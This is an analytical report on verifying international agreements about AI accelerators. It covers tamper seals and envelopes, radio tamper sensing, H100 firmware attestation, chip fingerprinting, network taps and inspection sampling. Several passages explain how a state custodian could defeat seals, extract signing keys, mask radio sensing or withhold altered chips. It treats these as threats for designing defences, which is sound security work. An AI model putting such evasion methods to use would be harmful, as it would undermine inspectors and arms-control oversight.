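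IBM improved such meshes over successive security modules. An early design from the 1980s used loops of thin wire set in epoxy. The later IBM 4758 had four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet, embedded in a chemically similar material so that someone cutting into the module would struggle even to find the conductors. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed the live, battery-powered chip of a commercial security token, and Anderson takes this as proof that a decent laboratory can get past wires in epoxy.

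The battery adds weight, limits how long the device can stay in storage and complicates shipping. When it runs flat, the device has to treat the loss of power as a possible attack. In 2018, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues presented an envelope that needs no battery. It contains a fine mesh of electrodes, and the random differences in capacitance between them serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF). When the device starts, it checks the mesh for broken and short-circuited electrodes. It then measures the capacitances, derives a key from them and uses the key to decrypt and authenticate the firmware of the system inside. The device doesn't store the key while the power is off. When the developers drilled into a prototype with a 0.3 mm bit, the capacitances shifted and the data inside became unreadable.

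To enrol such an envelope for inspections, the manufacturer would close it, let the device derive its key and record the matching public key. An inspector would then ask the device for a signature, as with a battery-powered mesh. A forger would need either a new envelope with the same capacitances or the key itself. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key exists in readable form inside the device while the device uses it, so the designer has to place the circuits that handle the key where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF. Deriving the key may also take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks on a running device, so they suggest pairing the PUF with active sensors.

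For an agreement that relies on inspections, the PUF envelope seems the more attractive of the two. It records damage done in a warehouse as well as in a running data centre, and it has no battery to replace on tens of thousands of trays. But its developers designed it for cryptographic modules, which give off far less heat than accelerators.

A camera can show who opened a tray, which no seal can. Enrolling a camera means fixing its position and giving it a key to sign its footage. Inspectors check the footage for gaps and for work that doesn't match the maintenance log, so a forger has to supply convincing footage or work out of sight. But a camera protects only what stays in view, as Harrison and colleagues observe about optical monitoring of circuit boards, so a tray that can leave the room still needs a seal.

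### Radio sensing on a running computer

Radio can monitor a much larger space than a mesh can. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with two antennas inside a metal computer case. One transmits, and the signal reflects off everything in the case before it reaches the other. The strength of the received signal at each frequency is a fingerprint of the interior, and opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes it.

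Enrolment starts with a reference measurement in a trusted place. The system then takes another 300 measurements while the computer is working and discards the 30% of frequencies that fluctuate most even without tampering. It then measures continually and raises an alarm when the deviation from the reference exceeds a threshold. An inspector could check the record of alarms or take a new measurement and compare it with the reference. To avoid an alarm, an intruder would have to restore the response of the entire interior, which Staat and colleagues consider practically infeasible because nobody can calculate exactly how a physical change will affect the signal.

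In tests, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they had gone in 16 mm. Detection was harder in a ten-day trial on a working server, because the processors alternated between idle and full load, making the temperature inside rise and fall. That trial used a needle 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio transceivers costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

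The results from the 117 positions make the system look somewhat better than it is. The needle could enter the server at 170 positions, but the team left out 53, nearly all in an area that the antennas covered poorly. Sensitivity is also low near the case walls, so the underside of the server's main circuit board would presumably be open to attack. More antennas could fill some of these gaps. Staat and colleagues left two kinds of attack to later work, those by someone with full knowledge of the system and those using an object that is not entirely metal.

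Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* that an intruder who builds or simulates a copy of the computer could learn how an intrusion changes the signal and then transmit a signal that masks the change. Their simulations with measured data suggest that this would often work. Their remedy is a board of 64 small reflectors inside the case, which the system switches between random, secret settings. If the intruder doesn't know the setting, the masking signal no longer matches the change. With the reflectors, fewer than 10% of intrusions went undetected at the most favourable frequencies. The system's security then depends on keeping the setting secret, which is easier than hiding the layout of a computer that anyone can buy.

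The same team found that a single running fan could make the measurement unreliable. They set the alarm threshold with the fan off, and the system missed about 24% of needle insertions without raising any false alarms. When they switched the fan on, 83% of the measurements without a needle triggered an alarm. A higher threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of insertions. The team then kept the original threshold and adjusted the reflectors while the fan was running, which reduced false alarms to 2.4% and misses to 20%. Fans had caused less trouble in the ten-day trial, apparently because that system used 7 GHz of bandwidth and could work without the disturbed frequencies. The newer system was meant to work with as little as 20 MHz, which makes it easier to comply with radio regulations.

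A radio fingerprint could in principle also supply a key, as the capacitances do in the PUF envelope. *Enclosure-PUF*, a talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, proposed this for off-the-shelf computers, which could then protect a secret without an alarm or deletion circuit. Staat and colleagues note that the talk included a live demonstration but no reproducible tests of tampering, and that someone would first have to show that the measurements contain enough randomness for a key.

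### Heat, pipes and repairs

An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe placing the enclosure's boundary either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

If a tamper-sensing mesh runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The silicon of a B200 covers roughly 16 square centimetres. Pushing 1,200 W through that area of ordinary plastic would take a temperature difference of more than 300°C, even if the plastic were only a tenth of a millimetre thick. So a urethane mesh like the one in the IBM 4758 could not go there. Some ceramics conduct heat hundreds of times better, but the designer would have to build the sensing conductors into the ceramic.

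If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to cross the boundary. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. Given the fan results, this would probably need careful testing. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and release its heat through an exchanger at the wall. The closed loop needs the fewest openings, but technicians cannot reach its plumbing.

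Data cables have to cross the boundary too. Encryption protects what they carry, though not the enclosure around the hole.

Repairs have been a problem for designers of security modules from the start. In early modules, a switch under the lid erased the keys whenever a maintenance crew opened it to change the batteries, and staff then had to reload the keys. Anderson considers the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent, because he could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better manufacturers had moved batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core. Similarly, an accelerator tray could keep fans, power supplies and replaceable network parts outside the enclosure.

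The remaining failures are those of the accelerator itself or its memory. A guard could watch the repair, but Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage can tell whether a specialist is using the right tools. It seems safer to remove the whole tray with its seal intact and open it later in front of technicians from both sides. The repaired tray then has to be enrolled again. In 2021, Garb, Obermaier and colleagues presented FORTRESS, a security module with a PUF envelope. Its design covers shipment and includes a procedure for re-enrolling the envelope.

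Every new enrolment gives the custodian a chance to hide tampering, because whatever is inside the tray at that moment becomes part of the reference. Harrison and colleagues note that comparing a device with its own earlier measurements cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first one. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the opened tray with a trusted specimen, perhaps using X-rays, before anyone closes it.

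### How seals and modules have fared under attack

The Los Alamos team spent 15 years trying to defeat seals. An attack counted as a defeat only if it left the container closed again, with the original seal or a counterfeit, and went undetected at inspection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported that the team had learned to defeat all 94 seals it studied. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 demonstrated attacks on another 198 seals. The team again defeated every seal quickly with simple methods.

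By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 attacks. Johnston reports that the fastest attack on each seal, carried out by one well-practised person with simple tools, took an average of 1.4 minutes, with a median of 43 seconds. The tools and supplies cost $78 on average, with a median of $5. Attacking each further seal of the same design cost another 62 cents on average, with a median of 9 cents. Half of these attacks took 12 minutes or less to devise. *ShmooCon talk 2010* (2010), a conference presentation on the same 244 seals, adds that over half were in use for critical applications and that 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards.

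Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones. The price of the seals varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds on average to the time an attack took.

These results are less conclusive than they look, because the team tested few of its attacks on real inspectors under realistic conditions. It used blind or double-blind tests for only 7% of the attacks and informal tests for another 7%. For 52%, the seal's users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. Johnston also found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals, and more demanding ones for another 27%. He recommends showing inspectors samples of attacked seals and letting them practise, so a data centre that buys the best seal on the market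 would still need to train its inspectors.

The IBM 4758 did far better physically, and its keys leaked only through the interface of its banking software. Its developers had formally verified the underlying operating system, which means they proved mathematically that it met its specification. Most of the interface's flaws came from older devices that the module had to stay compatible with. Other manufacturers have had worse problems. In 2019 two researchers found a flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them install their own firmware, which stayed on the module and could extract all its secrets.

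For circuit boards, test results are too inconsistent to rank the tamper detection methods. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks and concluded that sound cryptographic design, carefully implemented, could have prevented most of them. They found few studies that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no comprehensive study of how much readings vary with the environment or between newly made boards. Most researchers test their own detection method on attacks they chose, so a method that detects every attack in its trial may still be worse than one that missed several harder attacks.

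### Defeating ten thousand seals

Petrie and Aarne doubt that a state could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected. The labour alone would not stop a state. At the Los Alamos averages, forging 10,000 seals would take one person 233 hours, or about six working weeks, and $6,200 in supplies. Even if the seals on AI chips took a hundred times as long and cost a hundred times as much, a dozen people could finish the job in a year for $620,000 plus wages, while 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each are worth $300 million.

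The argument is stronger if some forgeries are flawed. Suppose 1% of forged seals look suspicious. If inspectors examined 1,000 forged seals, the chance that all would pass would be about one in 23,000. But inspectors who take a random sample would have to examine many chips to see that many forgeries. In the worked example, the sample contains only three altered chips on average, so about 97% of the time the inspectors would notice nothing suspicious.

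A state that forged seals on an industrial scale would also make fewer errors, because it could inspect its forgeries with the same type of camera the inspectors use and redo the bad ones before the next visit. Inspectors can make this harder by recording features of each seal that they don't disclose.

Marks that an attacker can defeat only through laboratory work on each chip are a better obstacle, mainly because that work takes time. Suppose an attack on a PUF envelope needs one day on an ion beam workstation. Altering 10,000 chips at $100 an hour would then cost $24 million, still only 8% of what the chips are worth. With 30 workstations, the work would take about 11 months. Around 30 accelerators would be missing from their racks on any given day, and someone would have to carry each one past the cameras and back. The state could explain these absences as repairs, but the repair log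 would then have to include every chip. An enclosure that takes a day to defeat is therefore much more useful if inspectors also track where the chips are.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

Buyers of security modules usually rely on FIPS 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019 and largely refers to two international standards, ISO 19790 and ISO 24759. It has four levels. Level 1 requires little more than production-grade components. At level 2, the device must show evidence of tampering, for instance through seals or coatings. From level 3, it must also detect certain physical intrusions and erase its secrets in response. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

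Two products certified under the previous version of the standard illustrate the difference between levels 3 and 4. Staat and colleagues describe Amazon's level 3 key-management module as a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys. IBM's level 4 module, the 4767, has a mesh on all sides and sensors for voltage and temperature. Anderson calls the gap huge and says experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, but the standard adopted only the lowest three and the highest.

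The scale is awkward for governed chips because its second-lowest level requires tamper evidence, and the higher levels add a response to tampering that an agreement based on inspections may not need. A tamper-evident tray that is very hard to counterfeit could therefore rank below a metal box with a switch under the lid.

Even a level 4 certificate would not show that a device can resist a state. The 4758 had one under the original version of the standard, and it still leaked keys through its software. Critics of the earlier versions complained that they did not cover such attacks. That period's classification of attackers is also out of date. IBM designed the 4758 to withstand "funded organizations", but amateurs can now rent equipment that only such organisations used to have. A certificate also doesn't give the cost of breaking the thousandth device or the chance that an inspector would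 notice the tampering.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) indirectly support this view in *AI Security Priorities*. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Designing and building a tamper-proof hardware module to protect model weights ranked eighth in importance. There would be little reason to rank it so high if certified modules were already good enough against states. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

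### What a hostile test has to measure

Governments should want hostile tests of the finished enclosure before they accept it. The testers need its complete design, several specimens they may destroy, and a clear definition of what counts as a break. Staat and colleagues propose a similar test for anti-tamper radio, in which a third party tries its best to find a working attack.

The difficulty of repeating a successful attack matters more than the difficulty of the first one. Testers should keep going after they first defeat the seal and record how long each further success takes, what it costs and how many chips they ruin. They should also record how long each chip is out of service, since cameras and repair logs can reveal an absence that the seal doesn't show.

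Real inspectors then have to examine the specimens under data-centre conditions, without knowing which ones the testers have altered. The Los Alamos team could do this for only a few of its attacks, but deterrence depends heavily on it. In the worked example, the chance of catching the state falls from 95% to 78% if inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, and to 26% if they recognise one in ten.

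The trial has to be fairly large. If inspectors recognise all of 59 altered specimens, the organisers can be 95% confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than 5% of forgeries of that quality. To show with the same confidence that they would miss fewer than 1%, they would have to recognise all of about 300 altered specimens. Testing a similar number of untouched specimens would give the rate of false alarms. Most of the enclosures could hold dummy boards that give off as much heat as accelerators, which would save the cost of hundreds of real ones.

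Testers should first expose some specimens to the conditions real ones will face, including air freight, months of running hot, a repair and a second enrolment. In the ten-day server trial, processor temperature varied by more than 20°C, but Staat and colleagues warn that a device in transit may face much larger swings, along with humidity, vibration and shocks. Testers should also map the whole surface of the enclosure, because an average detection rate hides weak spots, and an intruder who knows where they are will target them.

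A state with hundreds of specialists may break an enclosure that testers failed to break in two months. When an attack fails, the testers should therefore report how many people worked on it, for how long and with what equipment, so that governments can judge how far a state could exceed that effort.

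## Recording changes to firmware and checking a chip's own reports

A custodian can change a chip's firmware over an ordinary connection without leaving any trace on seals or enclosures. The chip can check its own firmware as it starts and report the result. In the worked example, all 100,000 chips could report every hour, while the inspectors examined about 300. But these reports are harder to trust because the custodian holds the device that produces them.

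### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sequence for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on a working GPU.

It begins with a root of trust, a component that everyone has to trust because nothing checks it first. On the H100 this is start-up code that Nvidia fixes in read-only memory, and some boards add a separate controller that rechecks the first firmware. In a process called secure boot, a small security processor starts and checks the signature on the next processor's firmware before letting it run. That processor then does the same for the one after it. Some of the firmware files come from the host computer, which the custodian controls, but a file without a valid Nvidia signature should not run.

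Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in it, so it would still pass a signature check. With rollback protection, the chip keeps a version number in protected memory and refuses any firmware with a lower one. The stored number has to survive a loss of power and must never go down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares two ways to build such a counter. Flash memory can hold large numbers, but frequent rewriting wears it out and an attacker might cut the power in the middle of an update. Fuses that the chip burns one by one are very hard to restore, but a chip can have only a limited number of them. Fuses seem the better choice for firmware versions, which change a few times a year.

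The chip also measures each part of its firmware by computing a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. Nvidia burns a unique secret into every H100 at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with some of the measurements to derive the key that signs its attestations, and a permanent identity key certifies the signing key.

A verifier first checks the five certificates that link the chip's key to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one on the host, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the attestation, which contains 64 measurement records. It should send a fresh random number with the request for the chip to sign, so that the custodian can't resubmit an old report. The verifier then downloads Nvidia's approved values for that firmware version and compares them with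 the measurements. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

Nvidia therefore supplies the top certificate, the revocation service and the approved values. A rival of the United States would probably not accept an American company in all these roles. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacture publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that third parties can compare the lists. Governments could do the same with approved firmware values.

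### Changes that attestation exposes or misses

Attestation is good at detecting when a custodian has installed different firmware. Unsigned code should fail to start, and the report will show an outdated version that the counter still allows. It will also show whether the H100 is in developer mode, which relaxes some protections for debugging. If a physical attack gets unsigned code past the signature check, the measurements may still reveal it, because an earlier stage that is working properly will have hashed the altered code. To hide the change, the attacker would have to defeat that stage as well.

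But the measurements describe the firmware as it was at start-up. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in approved firmware can take control without changing the stored code, so the hashes will still match at the next restart. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses of roughly this kind in the H100's confidential mode. The GPU and its driver encrypt the content of their commands but leave much of the accompanying metadata readable and open to changes. Someone who controls the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands while the GPU continues to produce valid attestations. The team also read about 4.2 million control fields and found that 1,042 still returned values in confidential mode. There is no public documentation of what each of them does.

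Approved firmware can also sign false data. For instance, the H100 counts its arithmetic operations, but Ansari points out that these counters were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. If the custodian can reset a counter, unmodified firmware will report the wrong total. Other components on the board run their own firmware, often from different manufacturers, and attestation misses any firmware it doesn't measure. Attestation also offers no protection if a government has persuaded the manufacturer to approve a malicious version.

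If someone discovers a flaw in a firmware version, old attestations show which chips ran that version and when, so inspectors know which enclosures to open first. This works only if someone other than the custodian has kept the attestations.

### Logs and "all OK" signals

A custodian that stores its own reports can delete the incriminating ones. The usual remedy is an append-only log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Anyone who deletes or edits an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The custodian could recalculate the chain to hide the change, but other governments could detect this if they held copies of the latest hash. The log should include every firmware update, restart and attestation. If the chip also numbers its reports with a counter that survives power loss, a verifier who sees report 412 followed by 414 knows that one is missing.

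Petrie and Aarne's regular "all OK" signals shorten the time in which a chip can disappear unnoticed. If an attack on an enclosure takes a day in a laboratory, as assumed earlier, a chip that reports hourly would miss about 24 signals, but the custodian could easily fit the work between two monthly reports. Each signal should contain a new random number from the verifier, or the custodian could replay an old signal. This is awkward for developers who want to cut their data centres off from outside networks, because a one-way link would let signals out but no random numbers in. The chip would then have to rely on a protected clock or counter.

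When no valid signal arrives from a chip, someone may have taken the chip apart in a laboratory, or a technician may have unplugged the wrong cable. If one signal in 10,000 fails for innocent reasons, a fleet of 100,000 chips reporting hourly will produce about 240 gaps a day. Most should end within an hour. A tray that stays silent for a day while the rest of its rack keeps reporting is much more suspicious, especially if the custodian didn't announce a repair. But a custodian planning to tamper could cause frequent network failures so that long gaps become normal.

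A signal that arrives shows that something with access to the chip's key answered, but not whether it was the right chip.

### Tying a report to one chip

When inspectors ask an accelerator for its attestation, the request travels through the custodian's network, so an untampered chip elsewhere could answer instead. The first defence is a register that links each board to a public key, with the matching private key held only inside that board's chip. A substitute chip would then sign with the wrong key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that the chip generate this key pair itself, because a factory that generates keys elsewhere and copies them in might leave copies behind.

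The register no longer helps if the custodian has extracted the altered chip's key. The custodian can then sign the reports on an ordinary computer, without a second chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to solve this by identifying the physical chip. They developed the method for location checks, where a decoy might answer for a chip that someone has moved.

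Tee and Happel's program makes the processing units of a GPU race to increment a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect which unit reaches the counter first, so the order of arrival is characteristic of the chip. The verifier sends a seed, a number that changes the details of the race, and uses each seed only once so that old answers can't be reused. Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, or 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight runs from each set as a reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

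That would not yet be good enough for a large fleet. If 1.5% of checks failed, about 1,500 honest chips out of 100,000 would look like stand-ins in every round. The test also matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 chips, whereas an inspector usually wants to know whether a fingerprint belongs to one particular chip. That requires a limit on how much it may differ from the reference, and fingerprints from the same H200 occasionally varied a lot. With eight reference runs per seed, registering a chip for a year of daily checks would also occupy it for about 2.4 hours before sale.

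Tee and Happel did not establish whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts or changes in temperature. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results for a different fingerprint, based on the response times of different parts of a GPU. It hardly changed during a run, even under heavy load. But the experiment used only two GPUs, of different models, so it doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model.

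It is also unclear whether a state could simulate a chip quickly enough to forge its fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones can't be sure of passing the next check.

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify the chip without revealing its condition. An altered H200 is still the same piece of silicon and would presumably pass, unless the alteration happened to disturb the race. Fingerprints can therefore stop an untouched chip from standing in for an altered one, but they don't stop the altered chip from sending a false report about itself. A PUF envelope is better suited to that problem because its key depends on an undamaged wall.

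### When the custodian has the key

Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can make an altered chip report that it is unaltered. The approved measurements are not secret, so a custodian with the key can copy them into a report and sign it. The certificates are then valid, the measurements match, the "all OK" signals arrive on time, and the log entries look normal.

Tee and Happel think a laboratory with ion beams or laser microscopes might be able to extract the keys from Nvidia's chips. Research in 2025 showed that attackers with physical access could defeat the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors. This also affects the GPU, because its confidential mode depends on the processor's. Chipmakers generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, the sets of attacks they try to withstand. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat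 model covers an attacker who controls the host, intercepts traffic to the GPU, tries to replace its firmware or pulls it out of the server, but not one who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside. That limit may be sensible for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but if the custodian is a state with its own laboratories, the excluded attacks matter most.

Each chip has its own key, so a state that wanted 1,000 altered chips to report normally would still have to extract 1,000 keys. Gu and colleagues say that opening a modern GPU package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. If half of all attempts failed, the state would also have to explain about 1,000 dead chips. The theft of a manufacturer's key for certifying new devices would be far worse. The thief could invent identities that Nvidia's own service would accept, and the theft would leave no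 mark on any chip in the data centre.

### Checks outside the chip

Petrie and Aarne suggest backing up the chips' reports with tamper evidence, intelligence work and additional sensors, such as a power meter. If a rack reports that it is idle while drawing the power of a training run, the mismatch would be visible even if the report was signed with a copied key. The meter has to be outside the custodian's control, and a rack doing permitted work could use just as much power as one doing prohibited work.

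*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, goes much further. It is meant for rival states that trust none of each other's chips, and it does not rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys as the only layer of defence. Most of the evidence would come from network traffic:

1. Taps on the cables of a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred accelerators, hash everything that goes in or out. Both governments store the hashes, and the custodian keeps the data.
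2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The custodian has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
3. These computers repeat the declared work and check that it gives the recorded output. At least three separate systems do this, one trusted by the custodian, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
4. If the systems agree, they release only a short result that both sides have settled on in advance.

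A custodian with copied keys would gain much less under this arrangement. If it switched off a tap, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. If it used altered chips for secret work and sent the results through a tap, it would later have to attribute that traffic to innocent work, and that work would have to produce exactly the same output when the three systems recalculated it. The draft also proposes comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the time, since hidden work uses capacity even when it sends little over the network.

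Using the taps also requires trusting guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that every connection passes through a tap and that nobody gets data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. The scheme doesn't cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The author's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the system yet.

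One of two serious objections from readers of the draft was that repeating a computation exactly requires control over every piece of software involved. The author replied that common inference software (which runs finished models) already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the critic largely accepted this. Training remains harder to repeat exactly, and the author would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. This leaves a considerable gap if the main reason to alter chips is to train a forbidden model.

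The other objection concerns false alarms. The draft uses AI systems to judge whether the recorded work broke the rules, and a custodian could keep its violations close to the level at which these systems often make mistakes. The verifier might then start to ignore the warnings. The author acknowledges that a failed check doesn't show whether cheating, a software error or a random memory fault caused it, and leaves the procedure for investigating failed checks to later work.

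### If inspectors later find an altered chip

The records differ in what they would establish once inspectors had opened a tray and found an altered chip inside.

| Record from before the discovery | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with approved values | Something with access to the chip's key signed those values after receiving the verifier's random number | Whether the values were true, and what happened after start-up |
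| Attestation with other values | The chip did not report the approved firmware or settings | Whether the cause was deliberate, and who was behind it |
| Entry in an outside log | The report existed by that date, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the report was true |
| Gap in the "all OK" signals | No valid signal arrived during those hours | Why it didn't |
| Matching fingerprint | The registered chip was running and reachable, if the method proves reliable | Whether anyone had altered it |
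| Hashes from a network tap | Data the custodian produces later is, or isn't, what passed the tap | Work that sent nothing through the tap |

Suppose the inspectors make this discovery in June, after finding the same chip intact in March. The log contains approved attestations for the whole period except for a 30-hour gap in April. The tampering then most likely happened in April, and the custodian has to explain where the tray was during those 30 hours.

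The approved attestations are now very weak evidence, possibly including those from before the gap. The log can date the reports, but neither it nor the signatures can show when someone copied the key. The hashes from the network taps don't depend on the chip's key, so they remain usable. Inspectors can ask for the data behind the hashes from March onwards and have the work recalculated. If the custodian can't produce the data, it has failed a test it accepted in advance, although other governments would still have to be persuaded that the records are genuine.

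## Deciding how many chips to inspect and when

Inspectors can find an altered chip only if it is among the few they examine. In the worked example, they examine about 300 out of 100,000. Their 95% chance of finding an altered chip assumes that the custodian can't influence which 300 they see, prepare those chips for the visit or hold any of them back.

### The procedure

An inspection round would need five steps:

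1. The inspecting body keeps a register with the serial number, public key, location and custodian of every chip. Custodians report moves, repairs and losses as they happen, and the register closes to changes just before each draw.
2. Inspectors draw chips at random from the whole register. Both sides can commit to a secret number beforehand and then reveal it, with the two numbers together determining the draw. The custodian then can't predict the result, and the inspectors can't steer it towards a machine they would like to spy on.
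3. The custodian learns which chips it must produce too late to repair or exchange them.
4. Inspectors match each chip to its serial number and key, and examine its enclosure and firmware records.
5. A chip that the custodian doesn't produce in time counts as suspect until the custodian accounts for it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a similar scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Its chip register would begin at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. If a chip disappeared on its way to the buyer, whoever held it last would be responsible.

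The US government has nothing like this yet. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that these records total past shipments but don't show which chips are in a building today. BIS requires inventory logs only from a special category of approved data centres, which report twice a year.

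Even two days' notice of which chips will be inspected may be too long. A sample of 300 will contain only about three of the 1,000 altered chips, so a custodian that has the list only needs to hide its work on those three. If each chip takes a day of laboratory work, as assumed earlier, it might well finish in time. Inspectors should therefore announce only the site in advance and reveal the serial numbers once they are beside the racks.

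### The chance of finding an altered chip

Suppose a state has altered K of the N chips in a fleet, and inspectors draw n of them. The first chip they draw is unaltered with probability (N − K)/N, the next with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that they draw no altered chip at all. If the sample is a small part of the fleet, every fraction is close to 1 − K/N, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is roughly

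1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been altered, inspectors who check n chips at random will miss all the altered ones with a probability of about 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 chips. If only 100 have been altered, reaching 5% takes 2,994 chips by the same approximation and about 2,950 by exact calculation. The exact number is lower because each unaltered chip the inspectors set aside slightly raises the share of altered chips among the rest.

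Inspectors may also examine an altered chip and fail to recognise it. If they recognise it with probability d, each draw exposes the tampering with probability dK/N, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − dK/N)ⁿ

The table gives the approximate number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip in a fleet of 100,000.

| Chips altered | Inspectors recognise every altered chip | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
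|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 51,800 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because inspectors with a 10% chance of recognising each altered chip would have only a 65% chance of noticing at least one of the ten, even if they examined the whole fleet.

The number of inspections needed depends much more on the share of chips the state has altered than on the size of the fleet. If the state has altered 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million, about 300 inspections would be enough to find at least one of them. If it has altered only 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000.

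A larger sample can make up for inspectors who sometimes overlook a mark, but not for an attack that leaves no mark they could recognise, because d is then zero.

Inspectors also have to base their sample size on the number of sealed trays rather than the number of chips. If four accelerators share a sealed tray, a state that opens the tray will probably alter all four. Examining 75 trays would then cover 300 chips but amount to only 75 independent draws, with a 53% chance of catching the state. For a 95% chance, inspectors would need to examine nearly 300 trays.

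Sites pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the fleet is spread evenly over ten sites, and the state keeps all its altered chips at one of them. Inspectors who choose one site at random and examine 300 chips there have only a 10% chance of choosing the site with the altered chips, though they will almost certainly catch the state if they do. They therefore have to draw their sample from the whole register and travel to wherever the sampled chips are.

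### How long the state can use the chips

Even with a 95% chance of discovery, the state can benefit from altered chips before inspectors find them. If inspectors come every 90 days and the state alters 1,000 chips just after they leave, it can use them for 1,000 × 24 × 90 = 2.16 million chip-hours before the next visit. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.75 million chip-hours.

Inspectors could spread the same 300 examinations over the quarter, doing about ten every three days. With 1% of the fleet altered, they would find the first altered chip after 100 examinations on average, which takes 30 days. By then the state would have used 720,000 chip-hours, a third as many as before. It would still have one chance in twenty of going undetected for the full 90 days.

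The average of 720,000 hardly depends on how many chips the state alters. With 10,000 altered chips it would use compute ten times as fast, but inspectors would find one of them in about a tenth of the time. If inspectors examine r chips a day, the state's average gain before discovery is

24N/(rd) chip-hours

Governments could use this formula to set the rate of inspection. If inspectors recognised every altered chip they examined, they would have to examine 24 chips a day to keep the average gain down to 100,000 chip-hours in a fleet of 100,000 chips. If they recognised only half, they would have to examine 48 a day.

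Spreading out the inspections is especially useful against a training run. A state that needed the full 2.16 million chip-hours from 1,000 chips could finish between visits 90 days apart, but it would probably lose the chips before finishing if the inspections were spread out. The drawback is the extra travel, which means inspectors would have to live near the large sites or have the chips sent to them.

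### Chips the custodian can't produce

All these figures assume that the custodian hands over every chip the inspectors draw. If it is allowed to claim instead that a chip was lost, or burned out and was scrapped, the state can say this about the three altered chips in the sample and present the other 297, all of which pass. The chance of discovery is then zero, however many chips the inspectors draw.

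Limiting how many drawn chips the custodian may withhold without consequences helps only if the limit is very low. Allowing one per round cuts the chance of catching the custodian from 95% to 80%. Allowing three cuts it to 35%, and inspectors would then need to sample about 775 chips to get back to 95%.

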